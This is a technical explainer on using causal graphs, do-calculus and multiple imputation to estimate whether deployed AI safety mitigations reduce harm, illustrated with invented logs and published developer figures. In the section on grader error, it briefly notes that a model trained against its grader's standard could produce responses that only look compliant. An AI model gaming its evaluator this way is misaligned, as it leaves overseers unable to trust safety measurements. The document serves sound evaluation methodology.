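# Estimating whether a deployed AI safety mitigation works from incomplete usage logs, with causal graphs, do-calculus and multiple imputation

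## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that run AI systems keep changing them to make them safer, for example by retraining the model, adding a filter or sending delicate conversations to a more careful model. They then want to know whether the change reduced harm. Their main evidence is the usage log, which stores people's conversations with the system and the data attached to each one. Software or staff decided which conversations got the safety measure, often because those conversations looked dangerous, so the log is not experimental data. Parts of it are also missing.

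To estimate the effect of a mitigation from incomplete usage logs, the analyst first draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and uses the rules of do-calculus to express the effect in terms of quantities in the data. Multiple imputation then fills in the missing values several times with random draws from a fitted model, and the analyst computes the estimate from the completed datasets.

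### Mitigations and logs

A mitigation is a change to a deployed AI system meant to reduce harm. The variable A is 1 when the mitigation is on and 0 when it is off.

The simplest mitigation is a better model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a new version of ChatGPT's default model, trained with clinicians' help to recognise distress and point people towards professional care. As part of the same effort, OpenAI widened access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions.

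Routing is more selective. Before that release, OpenAI had announced that it would send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers), whichever model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that the router decides message by message. The mitigation can therefore apply to only part of a chat, so the analyst has to choose whether A describes a message or a whole conversation.

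A blocking classifier is a smaller AI system that looks for forbidden content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one used on the model Claude Fable 5. When the classifier detects a risky biology request, the request falls back to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. The classifier flags some harmless questions and misses some dangerous ones. An August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, so having the classifier on in July is not quite the same treatment as having it on in September.

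Some mitigations carry information from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. A user's messages in one chat therefore help determine whether a later chat gets the mitigation.

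A=1 could mean that the classifier is installed, that it fired, or that another model answered. These are three different variables, and their effects may differ. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers run on every request, and users can turn off automatic model switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, so a classifier can fire without another model answering.

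WildChat-4.8M is a public example of a usage log. It contains conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to GPT models. According to its Hugging Face page, each message is stored with its text, the writer's role (user or assistant), a timestamp, the language, the country and state, a hashed IP address (a scrambled form of the network address), some browser information and a true-or-false flag for toxic content. Each conversation also has a count of turns and a list of moderation categories such as harassment.

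Such a record contains little information about who was typing. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses WildChat to study how people's use of chatbots changes over time, could link conversations to a user only through the hashed address and the location. After removing addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, the study had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, and it presents its results about individual users cautiously.

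A log also doesn't record whether a response was harmful. A grader, which can be a model or a person, has to label each conversation as harmful or not to supply the outcome Y, where Y=1 means a harmful response. A developer's own log should at least contain A. For instance, Anthropic's product labels each answer given after a switch with the model that produced it.

### A mitigation that seems to do damage

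In an invented example, a log holds 100,000 conversations, and a variable X records how risky each one was before the system responded. Of these, 90,000 were low-risk and 10,000 were high-risk. The mitigation, which could be a router with an imperfect detector, is on in 10% of the low-risk conversations and 80% of the high-risk ones. In low-risk conversations, a harmful response occurs 1% of the time with the mitigation off and 0.5% with it on. In high-risk conversations, the rates are 20% and 10%.

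| Conversations | Mitigation on | Harmful | Mitigation off | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9,000 | 45 (0.5%) | 81,000 | 810 (1%) |
| High-risk | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 2,000 | 400 (20%) |
| All | 17,000 | 845 (4.97%) | 83,000 | 1,210 (1.46%) |

The mitigation halves harm in each group. But the bottom row alone makes it look as if the mitigation more than triples harm, with harmful responses in 4.97% of conversations with it and 1.46% of those without it. This happens because high-risk conversations make up 47% of the conversations with the mitigation on and 2.4% of those with it off.

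High-risk chats are far rarer in practice than in the example. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The trap in the example is common, however. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends harder queries to a larger model, which makes that model look worse in the logs than a smaller model that gets easier queries.

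Statisticians call such a change of sign Simpson's reversal. A theorem in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) shows why the bottom row cannot be the effect of the mitigation. If an action raises the probability of an event in every subgroup, or lowers it in every subgroup, it must do the same in the whole population, provided that it does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Switching the router on for everybody would lower harm among both low-risk and high-risk chats, so it would lower harm overall as long as people kept starting the same conversations. The figures 4.97% and 1.46% are correct, but they do not measure the mitigation's effect.

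### Seeing and setting

P(Y=1 | A=1) is the probability of harm in conversations where the mitigation happened to be on. A developer wants to know how often harm would occur if the mitigation were on for everyone. This is written P(Y=1 | do(A=1)), where the do-operator, do( ), indicates that A is set rather than observed. The effect of the mitigation is the difference between P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) and P(Y=1 | do(A=0)).

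Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines the operator through a model of how each variable gets its value. For the example the model has three equations:

x = f_X(u_X)
a = f_A(x, u_A)
y = f_Y(x, a, u_Y)

Each u stands for everything else that affects the variable. The risk level comes from outside the model, the router's decision depends on the risk level, and the response depends on both. The operation do(A=1) replaces the middle equation with a = 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Conditioning on A=1 keeps all three equations and selects the chats for which the router set A=1, nearly half of which are high-risk.

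Logged data alone cannot close the gap between the two quantities, no matter how much there is. In Pearl's medical example, the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not show whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Answering that question requires an assumption about what causes what, which ordinary probability notation cannot express.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues distinguish a third activity, imagining, from seeing and doing. Imagining means asking what would have happened in a particular chat if the mitigation had been off. Whether a mitigation works on average is a question about doing.

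### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a convenient way to write down the assumptions. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and following the arrows never leads back to the variable you started from. The example's graph is X → A, X → Y and A → Y.

Drawing an arrow assumes only that there may be an effect, and the data determine its size. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption, as Pearl stresses, because it rules out any influence at all. The example's graph has no arrow from A to X. This would be wrong if users noticed that risky questions got them a duller model and took those questions elsewhere, and in that case the proviso in Pearl's theorem could also fail. The graph also has no unrecorded variable that affects both A and Y, such as a tone in the user's messages that triggers the router and also tends to provoke bad answers.

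Much of the theory rests on the three ways in which a variable can sit between two others.

A confounder is a common cause, like X in A ← X → Y. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, use the example of students with a heavy course load, who drink more coffee and get lower grades. Coffee and grades are correlated although neither affects the other. Holding the confounder fixed, by comparing students with the same course load, removes this false association.

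A mediator is a step on the way from cause to effect. If A is the presence of a blocking classifier, the classifier changes which model answers, and the model changes the response (A → model → Y). Holding the mediator fixed is a mistake here. An analyst who compared only conversations that Opus 5 answered would remove this path and find that the classifier had no effect.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can make unrelated variables dependent. In Pearl's example, two fair coin tosses are independent until a witness reports that at least one came up tails. Then, if the first coin is heads, the second must be tails, but if the first is tails, the second is still equally likely to be either. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of two unrelated diseases, either of which can put a person in hospital. Among hospital patients,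 having one disease makes the other less likely.

Logs can also contain colliders, such as whether a user reported a conversation. Suppose users report conversations only because the response was harmful or because the mitigation annoyed them by switching models, and an analyst studies only the reported conversations. All of those with the mitigation off contain a harmful response, while many of those with it on were reported only because of the switch. The mitigation would therefore look protective even if it did not reduce harm.

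D-separation extends these observations to graphs of any size. A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set S of variables blocks a path if the path contains either a confounder or mediator that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has nothing downstream of it in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S in every distribution compatible with the graph. Zhang and colleagues note that if a path stays open, the two variables are dependent in at least one compatible distribution, but opposite influences may happen to cancel in a particular dataset.

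The example has two paths between A and Y. The path A → Y is the effect of A on Y, and the path A ← X → Y runs through the confounder X. Both are open when nothing is held fixed, so the raw comparison mixes the effect with confounding. Adjusting for X corrects this because holding X fixed blocks the second path and leaves the effect.

The criterion also lets us test a graph against data. If the mitigation did nothing, the graph would have no arrow A → Y, X would d-separate A from Y, and harm would be equally common with and without the mitigation within each risk group. In the log, the harm rates among high-risk chats are 10% and 20%, so that graph is wrong. The full graph, with all three arrows, implies no d-separation, so no pattern in X, A and Y could contradict it.

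An effect is identified when the assumed graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine it uniquely. Identification does not depend on sample size. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an automated grader that favours long responses, with no unbiased human labels to check it against. Grading more conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

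### Missing records

Every record in the example has been complete so far. In a real log some values are absent, and a missingness indicator R marks them, with R=1 when a value is missing and R=0 when it is present. What an analyst can do about the gaps depends on why they arose. Mohan and Pearl (2019), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, illustrate the standard classes with a school survey in which some students do not give their weight:

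- Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when missingness is unrelated to any variable, as when students lose their questionnaires by accident.
- Data are missing at random (MAR) when missingness is unrelated to the missing values once the fully observed variables are known, as when teenagers of a certain age refuse to answer and the school has everyone's age on file.
- Data are missing not at random (MNAR) in all other cases, as when obese students keep their weight to themselves out of embarrassment.

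Data can be MAR even when the gaps follow a strong pattern, as long as fully recorded variables account for it, so the name "missing at random" misleads many people. If a developer has graders label most of the high-risk chats and few of the low-risk ones, choosing at random within each group, the missing labels are MAR given X. When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it. If people delete chats because of what the response said, the outcome itself affects whether it is missing, and the data are MNAR.

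Gaps like these can ruin a comparison even when there is no confounding. In the example, looking only at high-risk conversations holds X fixed. Without the mitigation, 400 of 2,000 such conversations are harmful, a rate of 20%. If users delete half of those 400, 1,800 conversations remain, 200 of them harmful, and the rate drops to 11.1%. The rate with the mitigation is still 10%, so a mitigation that halves harm appears to reduce it by only a tenth. An estimate from a usage log therefore has to deal with both confounding and missing records.

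## What developers' before-and-after figures measure

Developers usually produce their published figures about mitigations with a simpler method. They measure how often a system responds badly before and after a change, then report the difference. For its October 2025 figures on sensitive conversations, for example, OpenAI measured a single update in three ways and got three very different results.

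### One update, three results

On 3 October 2025 a retrained model replaced the GPT-5 version of 15 August as ChatGPT's default. OpenAI estimated that, in real users' challenging conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe mental health symptoms, the update cut responses that do not fully comply with its guidelines by 65%. In the same category, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. On a test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of compliant responses rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI published the same measures for two other categories.

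| | Production traffic | Clinicians' ratings | Hard test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of 15 August |
| Conversations | Real | Challenging | Chosen as likely to draw out bad responses |
| Grader | Not stated | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Language models |
| Mental health | 65% fall | 39% fall (n=677) | 27% to 92% compliant |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fall | 52% fall (n=630) | 77% to 91% compliant |
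| Emotional reliance | 80% fall | 42% fall (n=507) | 50% to 97% compliant |

The test scores count good responses, while the other figures count bad ones. Non-compliant responses on the mental health test fell from 73% to 8%, so the comparable reductions are 65%, 39% and about 90%.

The choice of older model cannot by itself explain why the clinicians found the smallest improvement, unless the August GPT-5 handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o. If it handled them better, the comparison with GPT-4o should have shown the larger fall. The clinicians' sample was also fairly small. OpenAI gives the percentage fall without the two rates behind it, so 39% could mean a fall from 50% to 30.5% or from 10% to 6.1%. If about half of the 677 responses came from each model, chance is very unlikely to explain the first fall but could just about explain the second.

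The test set has a different weakness. OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so the old model was likely to score badly. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, but never on the same ones. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%, although the second is no safer overall.

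This selection may account for part of the improvement. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, violations fell by 47% and 44%, compared with 90% on the new mental health test and 95% on the new test for emotional reliance. But the retraining concentrated on mental health and emotional reliance, so the larger drops on the new tests could come from the selection, the retraining or both.

Unlike production traffic, a test gives both models the same conversations, so any difference in scores is due to the models, apart from grading errors and chance. That difference applies only to conversations like those in the test, though, and the conversations that matter are the ones in production.

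### What has to stay the same

If a developer releases a mitigation to everyone at once, A is 0 in every conversation before the release and 1 in every conversation after it. A before-and-after comparison computes

P(Y=1 | after) − P(Y=1 | before)

The effect of the mitigation in the later period is

P(Y=1 | after) − P(Y=1 | do(A=0), after)

The two are equal only if ChatGPT would have responded badly just as often in October as before had OpenAI left the model alone, that is, if P(Y=1 | do(A=0), after) = P(Y=1 | before). Nobody observed October without the update, so the traffic data cannot confirm that condition.

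In a causal graph, the calendar period is a confounder because it determines whether the mitigation is on and also affects the responses through everything else that changed. An analyst can't adjust for it as they could for the risk level X, because every conversation in the later period had the mitigation. The comparison therefore lacks overlap, which requires every kind of case to occur both with and without the mitigation.

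Several other things changed around that time. Along with the new model, OpenAI introduced the rerouting, the wider hotline access and the break reminders. The reminders may have shortened long sessions, in which OpenAI had found its safeguards harder to maintain. The Independent (2025) reported in September that parents would soon be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts and disable features. The user base was also growing, and OpenAI cautions that its estimates may change with users' behaviour and with its own methods of measurement.

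OpenAI links the 65% fall in its suicide and self-harm figure to "additional safeguards and the improved model". For mental health it credits the model update alone, even though the other safeguards could have affected those conversations too.

A change in users can look like a mitigation's effect or hide part of it. In the invented log from earlier, 2.9% of responses are harmful with the mitigation off everywhere. If the high-risk share of conversations fell from 10% to 5%, the rate would drop to 1.95%, a fall of a third without any mitigation. If the developer instead switched on a mitigation that halves harm in both risk groups while the high-risk share rose from 10% to 20%, the rate would fall from 2.9% to 2.4%, so the mitigation would appear to reduce harm by only 17%.

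Looking only at challenging conversations reduces this problem but can understate the improvement, because whether a conversation becomes challenging depends partly on how the model responds early on. If the new model calms some users in the first few messages, their conversations may never count as challenging, and the hardest cases will make up more of those that do.

A comparison group would help. If some users had kept the August model while getting the same hotlines and reminders, OpenAI could have subtracted the change in their misbehaviour rate from the change among everyone else. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the other changes would have shifted both groups' rates by the same amount. Several weeks of earlier measurements would also help, since the rates can drift from week to week.

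### Compliant responses and harm to people

In OpenAI's figures, Y measures whether a response followed the company's taxonomies (detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour), not whether anyone came to harm.

A chatbot's responses can be graded as compliant even when the user comes to serious harm. In April 2026 CTV News reported that Google was facing a wrongful death lawsuit, which alleged that its chatbot Gemini had aided a user in his suicide. Google responded that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred the person to a crisis hotline many times. A grader might well mark each of those referrals as compliant, but the grades would not measure whether the referrals helped him or how the rest of the conversation affected him.

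OpenAI counts every response that does not fully comply with its guidelines, so the total can include harmless awkward wording as well as serious failures. If 50 of 1,000 non-compliant responses are dangerous, a mitigation that removes 650 of the milder ones cuts the total by 65% but leaves all 50 dangerous ones.

A mitigation affects a person's wellbeing by changing the model's response and, through it, what the person does next, most of which happens outside the log. Someone who dislikes the new model's caution may take the same conversation to another company's chatbot. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) acknowledges that transcripts do not show how people acted on the advice, and proposes follow-up interviews. Bad responses are much easier to count than injuries or deaths, and a fall in bad responses is some reason to expect less harm, but harm may not fall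 by the same percentage.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Even as a measure of compliance, a reported rate depends on the accuracy of the grader. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless responses that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate of harm is π, the grader reports on average

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

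The first term counts the harmful responses that the grader catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Suppose the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and a mitigation halves the true rate from 0.05% to 0.025%.

| Per million responses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 250 |
| Harmful and flagged | 450 | 225 |
| Harmless but flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All flagged | 1,450 (0.145%) | 1,225 (0.122%) |

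The measured rate falls by only 15.5%, from 0.145% to 0.122%, because most of the flags are false alarms, which the mitigation does not reduce. The measured drop of 0.0225 percentage points is much closer to the true drop of 0.025. For a rare outcome, false alarms therefore distort a percentage reduction far more than an absolute one. OpenAI notes the same difficulty in a footnote about detecting unsafe conversations, where it says its system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of them.

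If the grader's accuracy is known, solving the equation for π removes the error:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. The paper estimates sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have also labelled, and its confidence intervals include the uncertainty in those estimates. Its analysis implies that, with the accuracy assumed here, the uncorrected rate is too high whenever the true rate is below about 1%.

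For rare harms, though, the correction needs a very precise estimate of specificity. In the example, an error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity is as large as the true rate before the mitigation. People would have to label about 400,000 harmless responses to reduce the standard error of the specificity estimate to a tenth of that rate. Studying only challenging conversations makes this easier because harm is more common in them. If the true rate falls from 20% to 10%, the same grader measures a fall of almost 50%. But graders may find these conversations harder to judge. With a specificity of 90%, the measured rate would go from 26% to 18%, a fall of only 31%.

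Human graders also make mistakes. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of responses. Suppose each response has a right answer, and each clinician independently gets it wrong equally often in both directions. Agreement of 74% then implies that each clinician is wrong about 15% of the time. At that error rate, a true 65% reduction, from 30% to 10.5%, would look like a 37% reduction. Grader error could therefore account for much of the gap between the clinicians' 39% and the production figure of 65%, but the true rates are unknown, so the two figures may not actually agree.

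The problem is more serious if the mitigation changes the grader's accuracy. A retrained model may mention hotlines more often or write in a gentler tone, and the grader may then flag fewer harmless responses by mistake. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.05% but specificity rises from 99.9% to 99.95% on the new model's responses. The measured rate falls from 0.145% to 0.095%. Correcting the new rate with the old specificity gives an estimate slightly below zero, so the mitigation appears to have eliminated harm even though the true rate did not change.

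There is reason to expect such a change, because developers often train models against the same standard they use to grade them. OpenAI, for example, uses its taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance. A model could therefore learn to produce responses that look compliant to the grader but are less safe than they appear.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying the same correction to two models' grades can make the comparison between them less accurate. He compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers, using other language models to grade the responses. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma 3 was 12.7 points behind in the raw grades and 33 points behind after a correction that assumed equal grading accuracy for both models. The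 confidence interval for the corrected difference excluded zero. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma 3's responses and considerably better on Qwen's. Fiedler proves that the resulting bias is proportional to 1/J, where J = Se + Sp − 1 and Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity, so the same mismatch in grading accuracy causes more bias when the grader is weak.

Estimating accuracy separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from about −64 to +53 points. PPI++ starts from the human labels for each model and uses the automated grades to make the estimate more precise. Its estimate of the difference had the right sign but was about 15 points, roughly three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference with its uncertainty before trusting a shared correction. For a mitigation,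 people would need to label responses from both before and after the change.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines grading in a deployed system of AI agents that handle transactions, where the grader caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. If such a grader raises no false alarms and its sensitivity stays constant, it reports defect rates that are far too low but still measures the percentage reduction correctly. In one case, however, the grader flagged nothing, so a correction that assumes no false alarms returns a rate of zero, however many defects the grader missed.

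### Later figures from OpenAI and other developers

In May 2026 OpenAI reported results for its safety summaries, the notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Within single long conversations, they improved by 16% and 50% respectively. All four figures come from internal tests that emulate high-risk situations, not from live traffic.

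The 52% and 39% happen to match two of the clinicians' figures from October, but they measure increases in good responses, whereas the clinicians measured decreases in bad ones. If they are relative increases, the reduction in unsafe responses depends on starting points that OpenAI did not publish. A 39% increase from 60% to 83% would remove more than half of the unsafe responses, while one from 30% to 42% would remove about a sixth. An improvement also does not establish that a product is safe enough. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media reached that verdict in October 2026 after its own tests.

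Anthropic's figures also depend heavily on the test. In December 2025, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the older Opus 4.1 on suicide and self-harm. Appropriate responses to single messages that involved clear risk rose from 97.2% to 98.6%, which halved the failures. In longer simulated conversations, they rose from 56% to 86%, or 68% fewer failures. In a third test, the models had to continue real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and the score rose from 36% to 91%, or 86% fewer failures. These tests measure the model rather than the product people use, because Anthropic ran them without the system prompt. On Claude's website, this prompt gives the model standing instructions, including guidance for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

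Anthropic used an automated grader to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, in live traffic. The grader found it in 9% of about 38,000 personal guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained Opus 4.7 partly on invented relationship scenarios, and the new model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Anthropic measured this difference in a test rather than in live traffic, by having the models continue conversations that earlier versions had handled sycophantically. It says that many things change between model generations, so it cannot tell how much the new training data contributed without a counterfactual.

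Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives automated safety results only as changes from the previous model, such as +0.10% for text and −0.33% for images, without the underlying rates. Staff reviewed the losses and found that nearly all were false positives or not egregious. Google had also improved its tests, so the results are not directly comparable with those for earlier models. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announces changes to Gemini's crisis support but gives no before-and-after figures.

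Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) contains none either. More than 75 clinicians reviewed its chatbot's responses to hundreds of prompts, and Meta reported how it would use their feedback but not how the responses scored. People check every chat that Meta's software flags before Meta alerts a parent, so Meta could count how many of the flags are false alarms. It would also have to review a sample of unflagged chats to find out how many teenagers in distress the software misses.

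## From a causal graph to a formula the logs can fill

Routers and classifiers act on some conversations and not on others, so the analyst can compare cases with and without the mitigation in a single week's log instead of comparing one month with another. But the two groups of conversations also differ in other ways, so P(Y=1 | A=1) may differ from P(Y=1 | do(A=1)), which is the quantity the analyst needs. Do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains the do-operator until it contains only quantities in the data. Pearl introduced the rules in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995).

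### The three rules

Each rule involves an outcome Y, variables A already set by someone, variables W the analyst observes, and variables Z that the rule deals with. Lowercase letters stand for particular values. To check whether a rule applies, the analyst erases some arrows from the graph and tests for d-separation. Erasing the arrows into a variable represents setting it, because its usual causes no longer affect it. Erasing the arrows out of a variable removes its effects and leaves only the non-causal paths between it and the outcome.

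**Rule 1, dropping or adding an observation:**

P(y | do(a), z, w) = P(y | do(a), w)

if A and W d-separate Y from Z once the arrows into A are gone. An observation that carries no further information about the outcome makes no difference.

**Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation:**

P(y | do(a), do(z), w) = P(y | do(a), z, w)

if A and W d-separate Y from Z once the arrows into A and the arrows out of Z are gone. When no non-causal path between Z and Y is open, setting Z and seeing it come to the same thing.

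**Rule 3, dropping or adding an action:**

P(y | do(a), do(z), w) = P(y | do(a), w)

if A and W d-separate Y from Z once the arrows into A and the arrows into Z are gone. An action that has no effect on the outcome makes no difference. There is one exception to the erasing: if W lies downstream of a variable in Z, the arrows into that variable stay.

For example, suppose a hostile tone both triggers a classifier and draws out harmful answers, and the classifier only displays a notice. In the logs, harm is more common than average in chats that display the notice, because the notice is a sign of a hostile tone. If the developer forced the classifier on in every chat, the rate of harm would not change, but the notice would appear whatever the tone. So P(y | do(z), w) and P(y | w) differ, and without the exception rule 3 would wrongly equate them.

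### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

The graph for the invented log is X → A, X → Y and A → Y, where X is the risk level. Ordinary probability theory allows the analyst to split the target by risk level:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_x P(y | do(a), x) P(x | do(a))

Two terms still contain a do-operator. Rule 3 turns P(x | do(a)) into P(x): without the arrow X → A, the only path between A and X is A → Y ← X, and the collider Y blocks it. In other words, switching the router on does not change how risky a conversation was beforehand. Rule 2 turns P(y | do(a), x) into P(y | a, x): without the arrow A → Y, the only path left is A ← X → Y, and X blocks it. The result is the back-door adjustment formula:

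P(y | do(a)) = Σ_x P(y | a, x) P(x)

The log contains everything on the right-hand side. Low-risk conversations make up 90% of the total and high-risk ones 10%, so the rates of harm are

mitigation on for everyone: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%
mitigation off for everyone: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

The mitigation halves harm overall, as it does within each group. The raw figures of 4.97% and 1.46% come from the same four rates, but they weight each risk level by P(x | a), its share among conversations with setting a, instead of by P(x).

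The same formula works for any set of recorded variables that meets the back-door criterion. The criterion requires that no variable in the set is downstream of A, and that the set blocks every path between A and Y that starts with an arrow into A. The number of turns in a conversation usually fails the first condition, because a change in the model's answers can make people stop sooner or carry on longer.

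Adjusting for an obvious confounder may not be enough. Suppose a risk score affects both the router's decision (A) and the response (Y), because the developer also passes the score to the model. Scores run higher in some languages, and the developer has released the router in only some languages. The user's mood affects both the score and the response. Adjusting for the score blocks the path A ← score → Y, but it also opens the path A ← language → score ← mood → Y, because the score is a collider there. Adjusting for score and language together blocks both paths, even though nobody recorded the mood. Pearl uses a graph of this shape to show that choosing which variables to adjust for requires a graph, not just a list of suspected confounders.

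### Using a mediator when the confounder is hidden

Now suppose the log has no risk level. Let U be the user's unrecorded intent, which affects both the router and the response. We may still be able to identify the effect if the log contains a mediator through which all of it passes. Let A be the router's flag and M be 1 when a more careful model answers. The graph is A → M → Y, with U → A and U → Y.

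The derivation starts with the effect of the flag on which model answers. Without the arrow out of A, the only path between A and M is A ← U → Y ← M, which the collider Y blocks. Rule 2 therefore gives

P(m | do(a)) = P(m | a)

Next comes the effect of the model on harm. The only non-causal path is M ← A ← U → Y, and A blocks it. The flag can therefore play the part that the risk level played before, and back-door adjustment gives

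P(y | do(m)) = Σ_a′ P(y | m, a′) P(a′)

where a′ runs over both values of the flag, whichever value the developer sets. To join the two results, the analyst splits the target by model:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(y | do(a), m) P(m | do(a))

No rule removes do(a) from the term P(y | do(a), m) directly. Pearl's way round this is to add a do-operator first. Rule 2 turns m into do(m), and rule 3 then drops do(a), because the flag has no effect on harm once someone has set the model. That leaves P(y | do(m)), which is already known. The front-door formula follows:

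P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ P(y | m, a′) P(a′)

The earlier invented log can illustrate this if we hide the risk level. The router flags 10% of conversations with harmless intent and 80% of those with harmful intent. Because of server load, the careful model answers only 90% of flagged conversations and also answers 10% of unflagged ones, regardless of intent. As before, the careful model halves harm.

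| Router | Model that answered | Share of conversations | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Careful | 15.3% | 4.97% |
| Flagged | Ordinary | 1.7% | 9.94% |
| Not flagged | Careful | 8.3% | 0.73% |
| Not flagged | Ordinary | 74.7% | 1.46% |

Harm occurs in 5.5% of flagged conversations and 1.4% of the others, so flagging looks dangerous. The formula's inner sum gives a harm rate of 0.17 × 4.97% + 0.83 × 0.73% = 1.45% if the careful model answered everyone, and 0.17 × 9.94% + 0.83 × 1.46% = 2.9% if the ordinary model did. Back-door adjustment gave the same figures when the risk level was recorded. The outer sum then gives a harm rate of 1.6% if the router flagged every conversation and 2.8% if it flagged none.

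Pearl illustrates the front-door formula with smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, where a hidden gene might cause both the craving to smoke and the cancer. Holding the mediator, tar, fixed would hide the effect of smoking on cancer, so the formula uses tar in two separate stages. *Estimating complex causal effects from incomplete observational data* (Karvanen, 2014) applies the formula to simulated data with a hidden confounder of this kind.

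Real mitigations will often break its conditions. If a flag also adds a hotline number to the answer, part of the effect bypasses M. If users can turn off automatic switching, as Anthropic allows with Fable 5, their intent may affect which model answers, and the graph needs an arrow U → M. If the careful model answered every flagged conversation and no others, two rows of the table would be empty. The example works only because server load varies for reasons unrelated to intent.

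### Three explanations of one log

Suppose the log contains only A and Y, with no mediator, and intent affects both. The graph has an arrow A → Y and a hidden common cause of the two, a pattern that Pearl calls a bow. No formula can give the effect from this log. Pearl proves such results by describing two models that fit the graph and produce identical data but have different effects. The table gives three such models. In each, 10% of users have harmful intent, and the mitigation is on in 10% of harmless cases and 80% of harmful ones.

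| Rate of harm, off → on | Mitigation halves harm | Mitigation does nothing | Mitigation raises harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless intent | 1% → 0.5% | 1.27% → 1.27% | 1.46% → 4.97% |
| Harmful intent | 20% → 10% | 9.14% → 9.14% | 1.46% → 4.97% |
| Rates in the log | 1.46% → 4.97% | 1.46% → 4.97% | 1.46% → 4.97% |
| Rates if set for everyone | 2.9% → 1.45% | 2.06% → 2.06% | 1.46% → 4.97% |

An analyst who sees only the third row cannot tell whether the mitigation works, however long the log is.

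One remedy economists use is an instrument, a variable that affects whether the mitigation is on but has no other connection with the outcome. Server load might qualify if the router skips some conversations at busy times. Suppose the router covers 30% of conversations in quiet hours and 10% in busy ones, and the harm rate is 2.4% in quiet hours and 2.6% in busy ones. Harm is then 0.2 percentage points lower when coverage is 20 points higher. If the mitigation had the same effect in every conversation, that effect would be −0.2 / 0.20, or a fall of one percentage point. Pearl notes that without some such assumption, an instrument generally gives only upper and lower bounds on the effect. The assumption is wrong in the running example, where the mitigation prevents 0.5 harmful responses per hundred low-risk chats and 10 per hundred high-risk ones.

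Adding an arrow or a hidden cause to a graph removes an assumption, so it can never make an unidentified effect identified. To be cautious, an analyst who is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the graph can draw it and try the derivation. If the derivation still produces a formula, that formula is also correct without the arrow.

### What completeness means

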